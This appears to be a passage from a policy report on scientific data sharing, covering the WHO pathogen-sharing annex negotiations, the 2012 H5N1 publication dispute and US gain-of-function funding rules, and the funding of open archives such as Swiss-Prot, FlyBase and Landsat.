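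Opponents say that this breaks the agreement already made in Article 12. Muhoozi's *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (2026) reports that eleven legal experts argue that the green and orange options give users access before anyone knows what their obligations will be, and that anonymous downloads would make those obligations hard to enforce. Third World Network and the Brazilian branch of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, both critics of the EU's design, submitted the experts' brief. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, adds that the annex cannot oblige states to share while letting users choose whether to join.

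The red option partly addresses this, since a country could insist on a contract first. But countries would face pressure to choose green in an outbreak, and a company could look for a similar virus from a neighbouring country that had chosen green. In its slides, the EU compares the proposal with today's fragmented rules and warns that an idealised system might not attract the companies whose contracts are supposed to supply the benefits.

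### Does access give leverage over manufacturers?

Both models assume, to different degrees, that a company will promise vaccines to get a virus or its sequence. In September 2026, James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns for access to medicines, argued in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that this assumption is wrong, because a company has no reason to make that promise if it can get the virus elsewhere. He added that restricting information hinders the collaboration needed to develop vaccines quickly, and that it may be technically impractical to prove which sequence a company used.

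The spread of the coronavirus supports Love's first point. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January 2020, two days after the first genome became public. Even if China had shared its sequences only under contract, laboratories abroad would soon have had their own samples. The first country to have a virus loses control over access sooner when the virus spreads quickly, as pandemic viruses do.

Indonesia's refusal seems the best evidence for the opposite view, because it led to the 2011 framework. H5N1 rarely infected people and Indonesia's strains were distinct, so the country remained an important source of samples for years. But even then it had little leverage over manufacturers. In April 2007, while Indonesia was withholding samples, the United States licensed its first H5N1 vaccine, made from a Vietnamese strain. The refusal worked because governments and WHO were afraid of missing the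 start of a pandemic. A country can use that fear to win a general agreement between outbreaks, but not to get doses from a particular company once the virus has spread worldwide.

Tracing sequences is as hard as Love suggests. Strobeyko cites estimates that 10 to 15 million people use the INSDC's data and users download all or part of the collection 34 million times a year. Of 743 other databases that one study examined, 705 linked to the INSDC or copied from it. A company could get a sequence from any of them, then change it before using it in a product.

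Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7*, a proposed text for the annex, would instead have each country require any manufacturer seeking to register or sell pandemic products to show that it had a binding agreement with WHO on access to those products. The requirement would apply wherever the company had found the virus, and scientists could share sequences freely.

This gives stronger leverage, because no vaccine maker can sell its products without regulatory approval. But it depends on the countries with the largest markets, several of which have resisted obligations on their industries. A government would also find it hard to withhold a vaccine from its own citizens during a pandemic just because the manufacturer had not signed with WHO. So the rule would have to make companies sign well before an emergency, perhaps as a condition of selling their ordinary vaccines, which goes beyond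 KEI's text.

Supporters of conditional access reply that delivering a sequence is not enough. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said in November that countries would share "rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On this view, the contracts benefit the suppliers, who might otherwise withhold samples, as Indonesia did. GISAID's growth shows that terms can encourage laboratories to deposit data. However, GISAID gained their trust mainly by promising credit, which costs companies nothing, so its growth does not show that companies would also agree to give away part of their output.

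Some scientists want to make access traceable without closing it. In October 2024, Carlson and Poisot's *Engineering data equity* proposed six principles for databases, abbreviated LISTEN: licensed, identified, supervised, transparent, enforced and non-exclusive. They argue that people misread open science if they think it rules out obligations on users, and that database designers can build these obligations in.

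A LISTEN database would be more open than the federated model because programs could still download the data automatically, as Nextstrain needs. It would be less open than the INSDC, so imposing LISTEN's terms on the INSDC would count as erosion. The sixth principle also does not answer Love's objection, since a sequence that one database holds non-exclusively may be available from another without any terms. LISTEN can help identify who used a traceable copy, but it cannot force companies to use that copy.

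The LISTEN principles may be most useful for deciding who runs the database. A 2025 Think Global Health article argues that the annex can't depend on an organisation like GISAID. It proposes that WHO's centre for pandemic intelligence in Berlin set up a database that follows the principles, using Loculus, the free software behind Pathoplexus. Countries might trust WHO's supervision more than a private group's, but WHO would have to pay for the database and withstand pressure from its members.

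Strobeyko's proposal combines parts of each side's argument. Companies would sign standard contracts for physical samples. Sequences would stay easy to obtain, with obligations beginning when somebody published, sought a patent or sold a product. Because nobody can restrict access to a sequence for long, the checks would come where users already have to deal with a journal or a government office. Companies in countries outside the treaty could still avoid some of these checks.

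The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has signed memoranda with several African countries that include terms for sharing specimens and data. *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) compiles these terms. African governments are negotiating bilateral access while the Africa Group is asking WHO's members to close parallel channels. A virus sent to an American laboratory under one of these memoranda could reach a manufacturer that has never signed a contract with WHO.

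## Security review of pandemic influenza research

In December 2011, seven months after WHO's members adopted the influenza framework, the US government asked two journals to leave out some findings about H5N1. The researchers had already written the papers and announced their first results at a conference. The resulting dispute is the best-known test of whether a government can restrict publication at that stage.

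American policy favoured openness under a 1985 presidential directive, which let the results of basic research circulate freely unless an agency classified them, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013). Officials could ask a journal to show restraint, but in 2005 they failed to dissuade the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from publishing a paper on botulinum, a potential weapon. The same year, scientists recreated the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, unanimously backed publishing the work in full, according to NTI's *Between publishing and perishing*.

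### The request to leave out details

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how influenza spreads between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had independently reached a similar result with a different altered virus. NIH had funded both projects to learn whether H5N1 could become contagious among mammals. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

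The NSABB reviewed both papers in October. Its members thought that health officials needed to know the main finding, but that the full papers would help somebody make such a virus. They recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would send those details securely to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. The US health department adopted this advice, and both journals held the papers while the debate continued.

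In February 2012 a group of influenza and public health experts met at WHO and recommended full publication, partly because a country that could not see the results might regard the secrecy as a breach of the new framework and stop sending samples.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. Members also heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was changing in the wild and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

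NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for both votes. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus might be as lethal as the strain it came from, and called his data "immediately and directly enabling". The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. The majority also said it would have to think again about a paper that did show how to make a lethal, airborne H5N1. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH that the review was flawed.

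Francis Collins, by then the NIH director, announced on 19 April that the government agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, nine months after his talk in Malta.

### Why nobody could hold the details back

The government could not enforce its request, because the board had no legal authority over either paper and the health department had none over the journals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks, which favoured full publication. Its editors then announced that they would not consider removing key details from any future paper or limiting who could read them. The editors of *Science* were more sympathetic and supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with people who needed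 them.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that when members recommended the cuts, the government had led them to expect a system for sharing the removed material with only some people. No such system existed. In March officials told them that legal and security obstacles ruled out "a sharing system for only some people and not others", according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which Imperiale said was a major reason the board changed its mind.

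Export law was one of the main obstacles to sharing the details with only a few trusted people. The United States restricts the transfer abroad of information that could help somebody build weapons, but it exempts basic research as long as scientists share the results openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit access to the details of their work. They could no longer discuss the work freely with foreign colleagues, and it became illegal to give the details to many of the trusted people without a licence. The international experts at the March meeting could read the papers only because the organisers obtained special American and Dutch licences, and the experts had to return their paper copies afterwards.

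A working system would also have needed rules that nobody had written. Gottron and Shea list some of the open questions, such as who would store the restricted details, who would vet applicants, and what would happen to a scientist who shared the details or built on them in a new paper. Controlled-access archives like dbGaP had answers to similar questions by 2012, but those had taken years to develop and researchers applied months in advance, while the board needed an equivalent for two papers within weeks.

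The US government also had less influence over Fouchier than over Kawaoka. NIH had funded Fouchier's work but did not realise how sensitive the results were until he submitted the paper, and by then it could not attach conditions to the finished research. Dutch law governed what he could do next. Classifying the work, the one restriction the 1985 directive allowed, would have had little effect on a manuscript in Rotterdam. If American journals refused a paper, foreign journals could still publish it, or scientists could post it online.

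Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta. He stopped discussing the details once the dispute began, but other influenza researchers now knew that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Knowing that a result is possible gives a skilled laboratory much of what it needs to attempt it. Cutting the methods would have slowed such a laboratory but not stopped it.

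### The Dutch export licence

European Union export rules gave the Dutch government a legal way to restrict publication. They require a licence to send abroad certain goods and information that could contribute to weapons, although basic research is exempt. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that nobody could send detailed information about the altered virus outside the EU without a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Submitting the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, would therefore count as an export.

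Officials had to act before Fouchier formally submitted his paper because, he told NPR, the journal would then have a constitutional right to publish it. Slides from a Dutch presentation at a 2015 biological weapons meeting, archived by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe the licence as the only instrument the government thought it had. A scientist who ignored the licence requirement risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

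Fouchier argued that his work was exempt because it was basic research. As the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen points out in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (The Trench, 2015), Fouchier had weakened this argument by telling other audiences that the work would help prevent bird flu or produce vaccines. He applied for the licence under protest and received it on 27 April.

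Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that scientists do not need an export licence to publish. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the centre had already obtained its licence and had nothing left to dispute. No binding judgment therefore settles whether the work was basic research or whether the state can require a licence for a scientific paper.

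Van der Bruggen said that Dutch scientists and their lawyers generally assumed that the licence requirement still applied. A researcher who wanted to challenge it would have to go to court before applying, and might wait years to publish. He also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though it would be available online worldwide within minutes.

The licence requirement was stricter than the American request because it bound the author and carried criminal penalties. But the government granted the licence, so it is unknown whether a refusal would have kept the details secret after six months of international debate and review by dozens of people.

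Voluntary rules had not prevented the dispute either. Fouchier had been on the advisory board for the Dutch scientific academy's 2007 code of conduct on biosecurity and believed his project complied with it. Van der Bruggen, who worked on the code, says it was meant to make scientists think about misuse, and that they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. The academy later proposed a permanent independent commission to advise scientists throughout a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, preferring to rely on its own export control and biosecurity offices.

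### From papers to grants

In March 2012, the NSABB advised the government to deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready. Funders have more power at that stage because they can refuse to pay. Over the next 14 years, the United States reviewed, paused and finally banned funding for some research, while leaving journals largely alone.

| Date | Measure | Research covered | Effect |
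|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Moratorium by 39 influenza researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Work stopped for a year |
| March 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins | NIH flagged 10 of 785 projects that used them |
| October 2014 | Federal funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Health department funding frozen until December 2017 |
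| December 2017 | Health department review | Creating a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic | Four proposals reviewed by 2024 |
| May 2024 | Federal policy that merged earlier rules | More pathogens and more kinds of experiment | Due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | NIH suspended 40 projects |
| July 2026 | Federal policy that replaced the earlier ones | Seven outcomes, with any pathogen | Funding banned |

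Fouchier and Kawaoka joined the moratorium, which the researchers first planned to last 60 days. American funding agencies said they would observe it too. The researchers ended it in January 2013, saying some countries had met the conditions for resuming safely.

Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That year American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild influenza strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved altered pandemic viruses, but they happened in laboratories that were supposed to be among the most careful in the country. A group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had measured the risks. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and could not predict its benefits.

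The department's 2017 rules ended the pause there and added a review above the level of the agency proposing to fund the work. Reviewers considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls the last test the "No Blue Sky" principle. Creating a pathogen that would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory adds a danger and gives little protection. He criticises the 2024 policy for dropping this test.

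Under the department's 2013 framework for H5N1, a project qualified only if its findings were likely to be "broadly shared". The 2017 guidance changed the phrase to "responsibly communicated", subject to any conditions in the grant. Epstein explains that wide sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely. The change let officials limit publication by agreement before an experiment began, which they could not do in 2011.

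Only four proposals reached the 2017 review. Reviewers approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff at American institutions, 63 of 361 said their institution did work that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research it was meant to catch.

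The definition became a political issue after COVID-19. NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan and had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules applied to it. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began in a market or a laboratory, and Epstein judged in 2025 that no definitive evidence supported either view. Much of the argument was about the term "gain-of-function", which broadly means giving an organism new or stronger properties. Critics of NIH used it for any experiment that made a virus more dangerous, while NIH officials meant only work that required special review.

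In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the separate policies with a single one that covered more research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the new policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy, which was released 14 months later.

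### The 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal agencies to fund an experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of these seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
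2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or transmissible
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be able to cause serious harm to society, such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or major farm losses. Agencies also cannot fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", or research abroad by people or institutions on the government's list.

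If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, a new independent body must review it and advise whether it falls outside the ban. The review should normally take no more than 90 days. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result, and universities must check those assessments. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The ban does not cover purely private research, and extending it to do so would need new legislation.

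Journals face no new obligations, though they "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on potentially dangerous research. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. A summary by ASPR (2026), the health department's emergency preparedness office, describes the policy as "not intended to impede" researchers' ability to publish. But a scientist whose project goes to the review body must accept a risk plan as a condition of the grant, and the plan can include controls on information, such as warning a journal before submitting a paper. Universities must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A laboratory could therefore agree to withhold some results years before it has any, although the policy leaves the details to each agency.

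The policy places fewer limits on AI than on laboratory work. Researchers may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed country, institution or person takes part, but the rules apply once they propose to make such an agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government did not ban AI in hazardous projects. The policy sets no tiers of access for the biological data that developers use to train AI models.

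Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place, according to its notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Supporters of a ban argue that peer review and voluntary restraint have not been enough. On this view, researchers who would gain a publication from an experiment should not decide whether everyone else bears its risks. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed gain-of-function experiments, called the 2025 order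 a "major step", according to Reason (2025).

Many virologists object to how widely the ban could apply. The American Society for Microbiology argued that stopping the listed kinds of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer laboratories and better training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

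Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, is less certain. He said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Much depends on how reviewers interpret the phrase about serious harm to society. For example, a study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug could produce one of the seven outcomes, but the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions. A university that guesses wrong risks losing five years of funding, so the safest choice for its lawyers is to tell the scientist not to apply.

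### Harms, benefits and abandoned research

Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to the two H5N1 papers in the 14 years since they appeared. This is only modest evidence that publishing them was safe, because the dissenters feared an unlikely event with enormous consequences, which would probably not have happened in 14 years even if they were right. Gottron and Shea note that recreating the virus would take knowledge and skill that the papers do not provide. That protection weakens as laboratory techniques become easier and AI tools give better advice, while the papers remain available.

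The documented accidents since 2011 came from laboratory work, not from published papers. The 2014 mistakes with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 would have happened whatever journals had printed. They are a stronger argument for better safety rules and closer review of experiments than for censoring papers.

The benefits of the H5N1 papers are hard to measure. Kawaoka and Fouchier showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the NSABB's majority expected the findings to help scientists recognise dangerous strains in the field. The minority thought that focusing on laboratory mutations might distract scientists from different ones arising in nature, and that surveillance was too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself advised looking for dangerous traits instead of a fixed list of mutations. Neither side had data on whether the papers would improve surveillance.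 Health officials could also have learned from a redacted paper that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that finding is an argument for doing the research more than for publishing every detail.

There is more evidence that the restrictions stopped research, including some that did not concern pandemic viruses. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, and that NIH also halted some research on antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (2025), a review of the virus's spread in cattle, argues that strict oversight and public hostility since COVID-19 deter scientists from studying how the virus might evolve. Its authors work in the field and would gain from looser rules, but their complaint is consistent with how few proposals reached reviewers after 2017.

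When a government withholds a finished paper, outsiders know that it exists and can argue for its release, as they did in 2012. Nobody can count the experiments that scientists never proposed, and unfunded experiments produce no data, so neither loss would show up in any measure of how open a database is. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus but regretted that the government would not publish detailed information about the risky projects under review. The new review body must report publicly on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details, but its reports will cover only the proposals that agencies send it.

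## Who pays for open archives in biology and Earth observation

Scientists can follow every data-sharing rule and still lose access to data because nobody pays to run the archive. Curated databases are most at risk because they employ biologists to read new papers and record what each gene or protein does, whereas GenBank mostly stores what laboratories send it. Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018), in *Funding knowledgebases*, report that salaries take more than 90% of the income of UniProt, the main protein database. If the salaries stop, the website may stay up for years while its contents go out of date.

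Many of these databases depend on research grants that last three to five years and favor new ideas, so the databases compete for funding with projects that often could not run without them. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* found that nearly half of the fossil databases it surveyed became inactive within five years, about the length of a large grant. Fewer than 15% lasted ten years. Some had probably served their purpose, but the timing suggests that many stopped because their funding ended.

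### Swiss-Prot charges companies, then stops

Amos Bairoch began Swiss-Prot, a curated collection of protein sequences, at the University of Geneva in 1986. Swiss research grants paid for it until officials decided that a database used worldwide should have international funding. In December 1995 its managers applied to the European Union. According to Bairoch's appeal to users, *SWISS-PROT should have been 10 years old in July 1996* (ExPASy, 1996), the EU's scientific reviewers liked the proposal, but more senior officials rejected it, apparently because they thought it would pay only for new features. Switzerland had money ready but could not release it until the EU approved the project.

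Bairoch warned that Swiss-Prot would disappear on 30 June 1996. Two drug companies were interested in turning it into a private database. Within about a month, more than 1,500 people and institutions in 39 countries had written in support, according to ExPASy's *SWISS-PROT funding crisis* (1996), and the Geneva government agreed to pay until the end of the year. The Swiss share of the work cost less than $500,000 a year.

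The longer-term solution was the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, founded in 1998, through which the government paid half the cost. Companies paid the rest. From September 1998 they needed a yearly licence costing €2,500 to €90,000, depending on their size, while academics still paid nothing. Users didn't need passwords, but organisations that hosted copies had to hand over their access logs twice a year so that Swiss-Prot's licensing company could see which firms had not paid. The managers said in SWISS-PROT (1998), their notice to users, that nobody should charge for the DNA databases in this way, because they held primary data that scientists had submitted to a public collection.

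The fees companies paid for Swiss-Prot raised far more than the Swiss government contributed. By 2004 the Swiss-Prot group had grown to 80 people, and the database had more than quadrupled in six years. The managers still dropped the fees after Swiss-Prot joined European and American partners to form UniProt and the new consortium received an NIH grant. According to a notice UCSC keeps with its copy of the data, everything became free to companies on 1 January 2005.

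The database's terms have loosened over time, but it has not returned to the public domain, where it had been before the fees. In 2006 UniProt adopted a Creative Commons licence that let anyone pass on the data but not publish altered versions (Creative Commons' *World's largest protein database under CC BY-ND* (2006)). Its current licence also allows altered versions, as long as users give credit.

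### TAIR and KEGG keep their fees

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a curated database on Arabidopsis, a small plant that many plant biologists study. The US National Science Foundation funded it from 1999, then told its staff in 2009 that it would cut the grant by a quarter each year and end it in 2013. The four remaining staff members set up a non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began collecting subscriptions in January 2014, first from companies and a few months later from academic users.

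*Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how TAIR tried to limit the harm of charging for access. Only subscribers get unlimited access to the newest data, but everything becomes free to download after a year, a delay that earlier sections call knowledge latency. Other users can view a few recent pages a month, and the poorest countries and students on courses that use TAIR pay nothing.

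Within 12 months, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year, close to the database's original annual budget. More countries also shared the cost. American taxpayers had previously paid for nearly everything, but China, which accounted for 22% of TAIR's use, now bought a national subscription. Visits fell by only about 2% between autumn 2013 and autumn 2015. That figure comes from TAIR's own staff, and because about half of users still had no subscription, it cannot show whether particular scientists found less than they needed. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) reports that curators were still adding data every week.

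KEGG, a Japanese database best known for its maps of the chemical reactions in cells, charges for bulk downloads. Its main grant programme ended in 2011, when the Japanese agency behind it decided to pay for linking databases instead of developing individual ones. Companies already needed a licence, and from July 2011 academics needed a subscription to download the whole collection, although they could still read any page on the website for free. *The KEGG subscription model* (2011), a post on the blog chem-bla-ics, gave the price as $2,000 to $5,000.

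People could still look up single reactions for free, but anyone comparing every reaction in hundreds of species, or building KEGG's data into another tool, now had to pay. Visitors to the free website more than doubled in three years, but the smaller group who needed the whole collection could still have shrunk. By 2022 public money covered only about a tenth of the cost (Kanehisa, 2022, *KEGG as a self-sustaining database*). Minoru Kanehisa, who runs KEGG, had told users in 2011 that it "has never been a public database", because no government had ever committed to it for the long term. On that view he broke no promise, although many biologists had taken free access as one.

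### FlyBase loses its grant in 2025

The US genome institute had funded FlyBase, a database of research on fruit-fly genes, since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University. The latest grant was supposed to run until January 2029, but in May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled it along with more than $2 billion in other funding to Harvard. The cancellation was unrelated to FlyBase's work. FlyBase lost over $2 million a year, and its teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge in England, which were paid through Harvard, lost their funding (FlyBase (2025)).

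Harvard paid the staff for a few months, then laid off all eight. FlyBase asked its users for help, and its American team had raised about $150,000 by the autumn, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. The Wellcome Trust and private donors helped keep the website and some curation going.

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the cuts to Harvard were unconstitutional. The genome institute later restored funding to the American teams but not to Cambridge, which did most of the new curation. FlyBase (2026) warned in March that the database would become "frozen in its current state" without yearly contributions from laboratories. It suggests $250 a year for each fly researcher. At that rate, 8,000 people would have to pay to match the old grant, though Cambridge needs only part of that sum. FlyBase still published a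 new release in June 2026.

FlyBase plans to merge into the Alliance of Genome Resources, which pools databases on several laboratory animals, by 2028. WormBase, the equivalent database for the worm whose researchers began daily data release, has already started merging. It scheduled its last release for November 2025, after which its website would become an archive and its curators would work for the Alliance (Alliance of Genome Resources' *Announcing the Final Release of WormBase*). Merging saves money on software, but it also makes more databases depend on the same American institute.

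For *Sustainability during instability* (2025), Imker interviewed the people behind nine long-running databases that had received US federal funding. They expected data to become harder to get and reuse, and some were already spending their time looking for money instead of improving their databases. In Third World Network's 2026 letter to WHO, *Urgent Concerns Regarding WHO Pathogen-Sharing Practices and the PABS Annex Negotiations*, campaign groups say that SNP-SEEK, a previously free rice genetics database, has begun charging for subscriptions. They cite this as evidence that a database's terms can change at any time.

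By contrast, the European Commission awarded €57 million to three open databases in October 2026, including €30 million for UniProt, according to *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026).

### Landsat goes from cheap to expensive to free

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. Each image, or scene, covers an area about 185 kilometres wide. At first, the US Geological Survey (USGS) sold scenes for little more than the cost of copying them.

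| Period | Seller | Typical price of a scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1978 | USGS | $20 |
| 1979–1982 | USGS | $200 |
| 1983–1998 | The US weather agency, then a private company | $3,000–4,000 |
| 1999–2008 | USGS | $600 |
| Since 2009 | USGS | Free |

The Carter and Reagan administrations thought a private company could run the Landsat satellites at a profit, as companies already did with communications satellites. Under the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984, the government handed sales to EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes and RCA. EOSAT charged up to $4,400 a scene and barred customers from sharing copies. The 100 scenes needed for a deforestation study would have cost about $2,000 in 1975 and $440,000 at EOSAT's highest price. Many university scientists stopped using new images or studied smaller areas.

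EOSAT never found enough customers to pay for new satellites, so the government kept subsidising the programme. In 1989 the government nearly switched off both working satellites because no agency had budgeted to run them. The company also recorded fewer scenes of places where it expected no buyers, and lowering the price later could not fill those gaps in the archive.

Congress ended the experiment in 1992 with a law that returned future Landsat satellites to government control and limited prices to the cost of filling an order. Under that rule, images from Landsat 7, launched in 1999, cost $600 each. Sales peaked at about 25,000 scenes in 2001, worth at most $15 million at that price, while the next satellite cost about $855 million. The fee therefore could not pay for the programme, and it discouraged people from using the images.

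In 2008 USGS decided to put the entire Landsat archive online for free, and it finished by January 2009. Distribution rose from about 53 scenes a day to about 5,700. Download counts exaggerate the growth in use, since people take more than they need when images are free. The research done with the images is better evidence. Matthew Hansen and colleagues mapped worldwide forest loss in 2013 from 654,178 Landsat scenes, which would have cost about $390 million at the old price. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied about 24,000 papers that used Landsat and found that cheaper, less restricted images led to more and better research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained the most, and they often studied places near home that others had neglected.

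Free access has come under pressure since then. In 2018 *Nature* reported that the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, had asked its advisers to consider charging again. Supporters of a fee could argue that companies profit from the images and should help pay for them. The advisers had rejected the idea in 2012 and did so again in 2019. A fee high enough to matter would also have required a new law. The satellites may now be at greater risk than free access. In its 2026 budget proposal, the White House called the planned successor, Landsat Next, "gold-plated" and told NASA to look for something cheaper. If that leaves a gap in coverage, the archive will lack images from that period, though it will still be free.

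### The weather services' compromise

Weather forecasting depends on data exchange more than any other field in this report, because a forecast for Paris a week ahead needs observations from the Atlantic, North America and beyond. National weather services had exchanged data freely for more than a century, but by the early 1990s several European governments expected their services to earn part of their income, while the United States gave its data away. European services feared that private companies would get their observations for free through the international exchange and then compete with them for paying customers.

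In 1995 the members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) agreed on a compromise, Resolution 40, which divided data into two groups. Countries had to share "essential" data, such as severe weather warnings and the basic observations that forecasting models need, without charge or conditions. They could attach conditions to the commercial re-export of "additional" data, but researchers and teachers were to have free access to both groups for non-commercial work. Members gave a short list of essential data, and each country largely decided what to do with the rest.

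A weather service could therefore sell readings from a dense local network while still supplying the few that everyone needed. But the members did not update the list of required data as forecasting changed. Newer models could use far more detailed data than the list required, and the resolution did not properly cover oceans, air pollution or ice.

WMO's members replaced it in October 2021 with a single policy for all of these fields. Countries "shall" exchange "core" data freely and "should" exchange "recommended" data, on which they may still set conditions. Technical rules define core data, so the members can expand the list without renegotiating the policy. For weather, the rules require a worldwide network of stations that report every hour and are at most about 200 kilometres apart on land.

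Many poor countries could not comply with the policy even if they wanted to. When it was adopted, the least developed countries and small island states supplied less than 10% of the basic observations it required, largely because they had too few working stations. WMO and two other UN agencies set up a fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, to build stations and help pay to run them, on condition that the countries share the data. The fund pays for the work of supplying data whether or not anyone profits from them, unlike vaccine-for-virus contracts, which try to reward a supplier with part of a later product that may never exist.

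Rich countries can also fail to maintain their observations. In early 2025, staff cuts led the US National Weather Service to suspend or reduce balloon launches at several sites. WMO cannot force a member to pay for observations, and its policy can open up only data that has been collected.

### Several funders, copies and proof of loss

Swiss-Prot became free again partly because new funders replaced the fees. By 2017 UniProt received 38.7% of its money from the Swiss government, 32.5% from NIH and 25.4% from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which its member countries fund. If one of these three funders withdrew, UniProt would have to shrink but could probably continue. FlyBase lacked this protection because most of its money came through one grant to one university, even though it had three teams in two countries.

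Having more than one funder does not help if each waits for the others, as Switzerland and the EU did in 1996. A permanent line in a government's budget can be steadier. *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture* compared crop databases and found that those with long-term money from the US Department of Agriculture were the most secure. Relying on one government also has limits, since a single government could change the price of every Landsat image.

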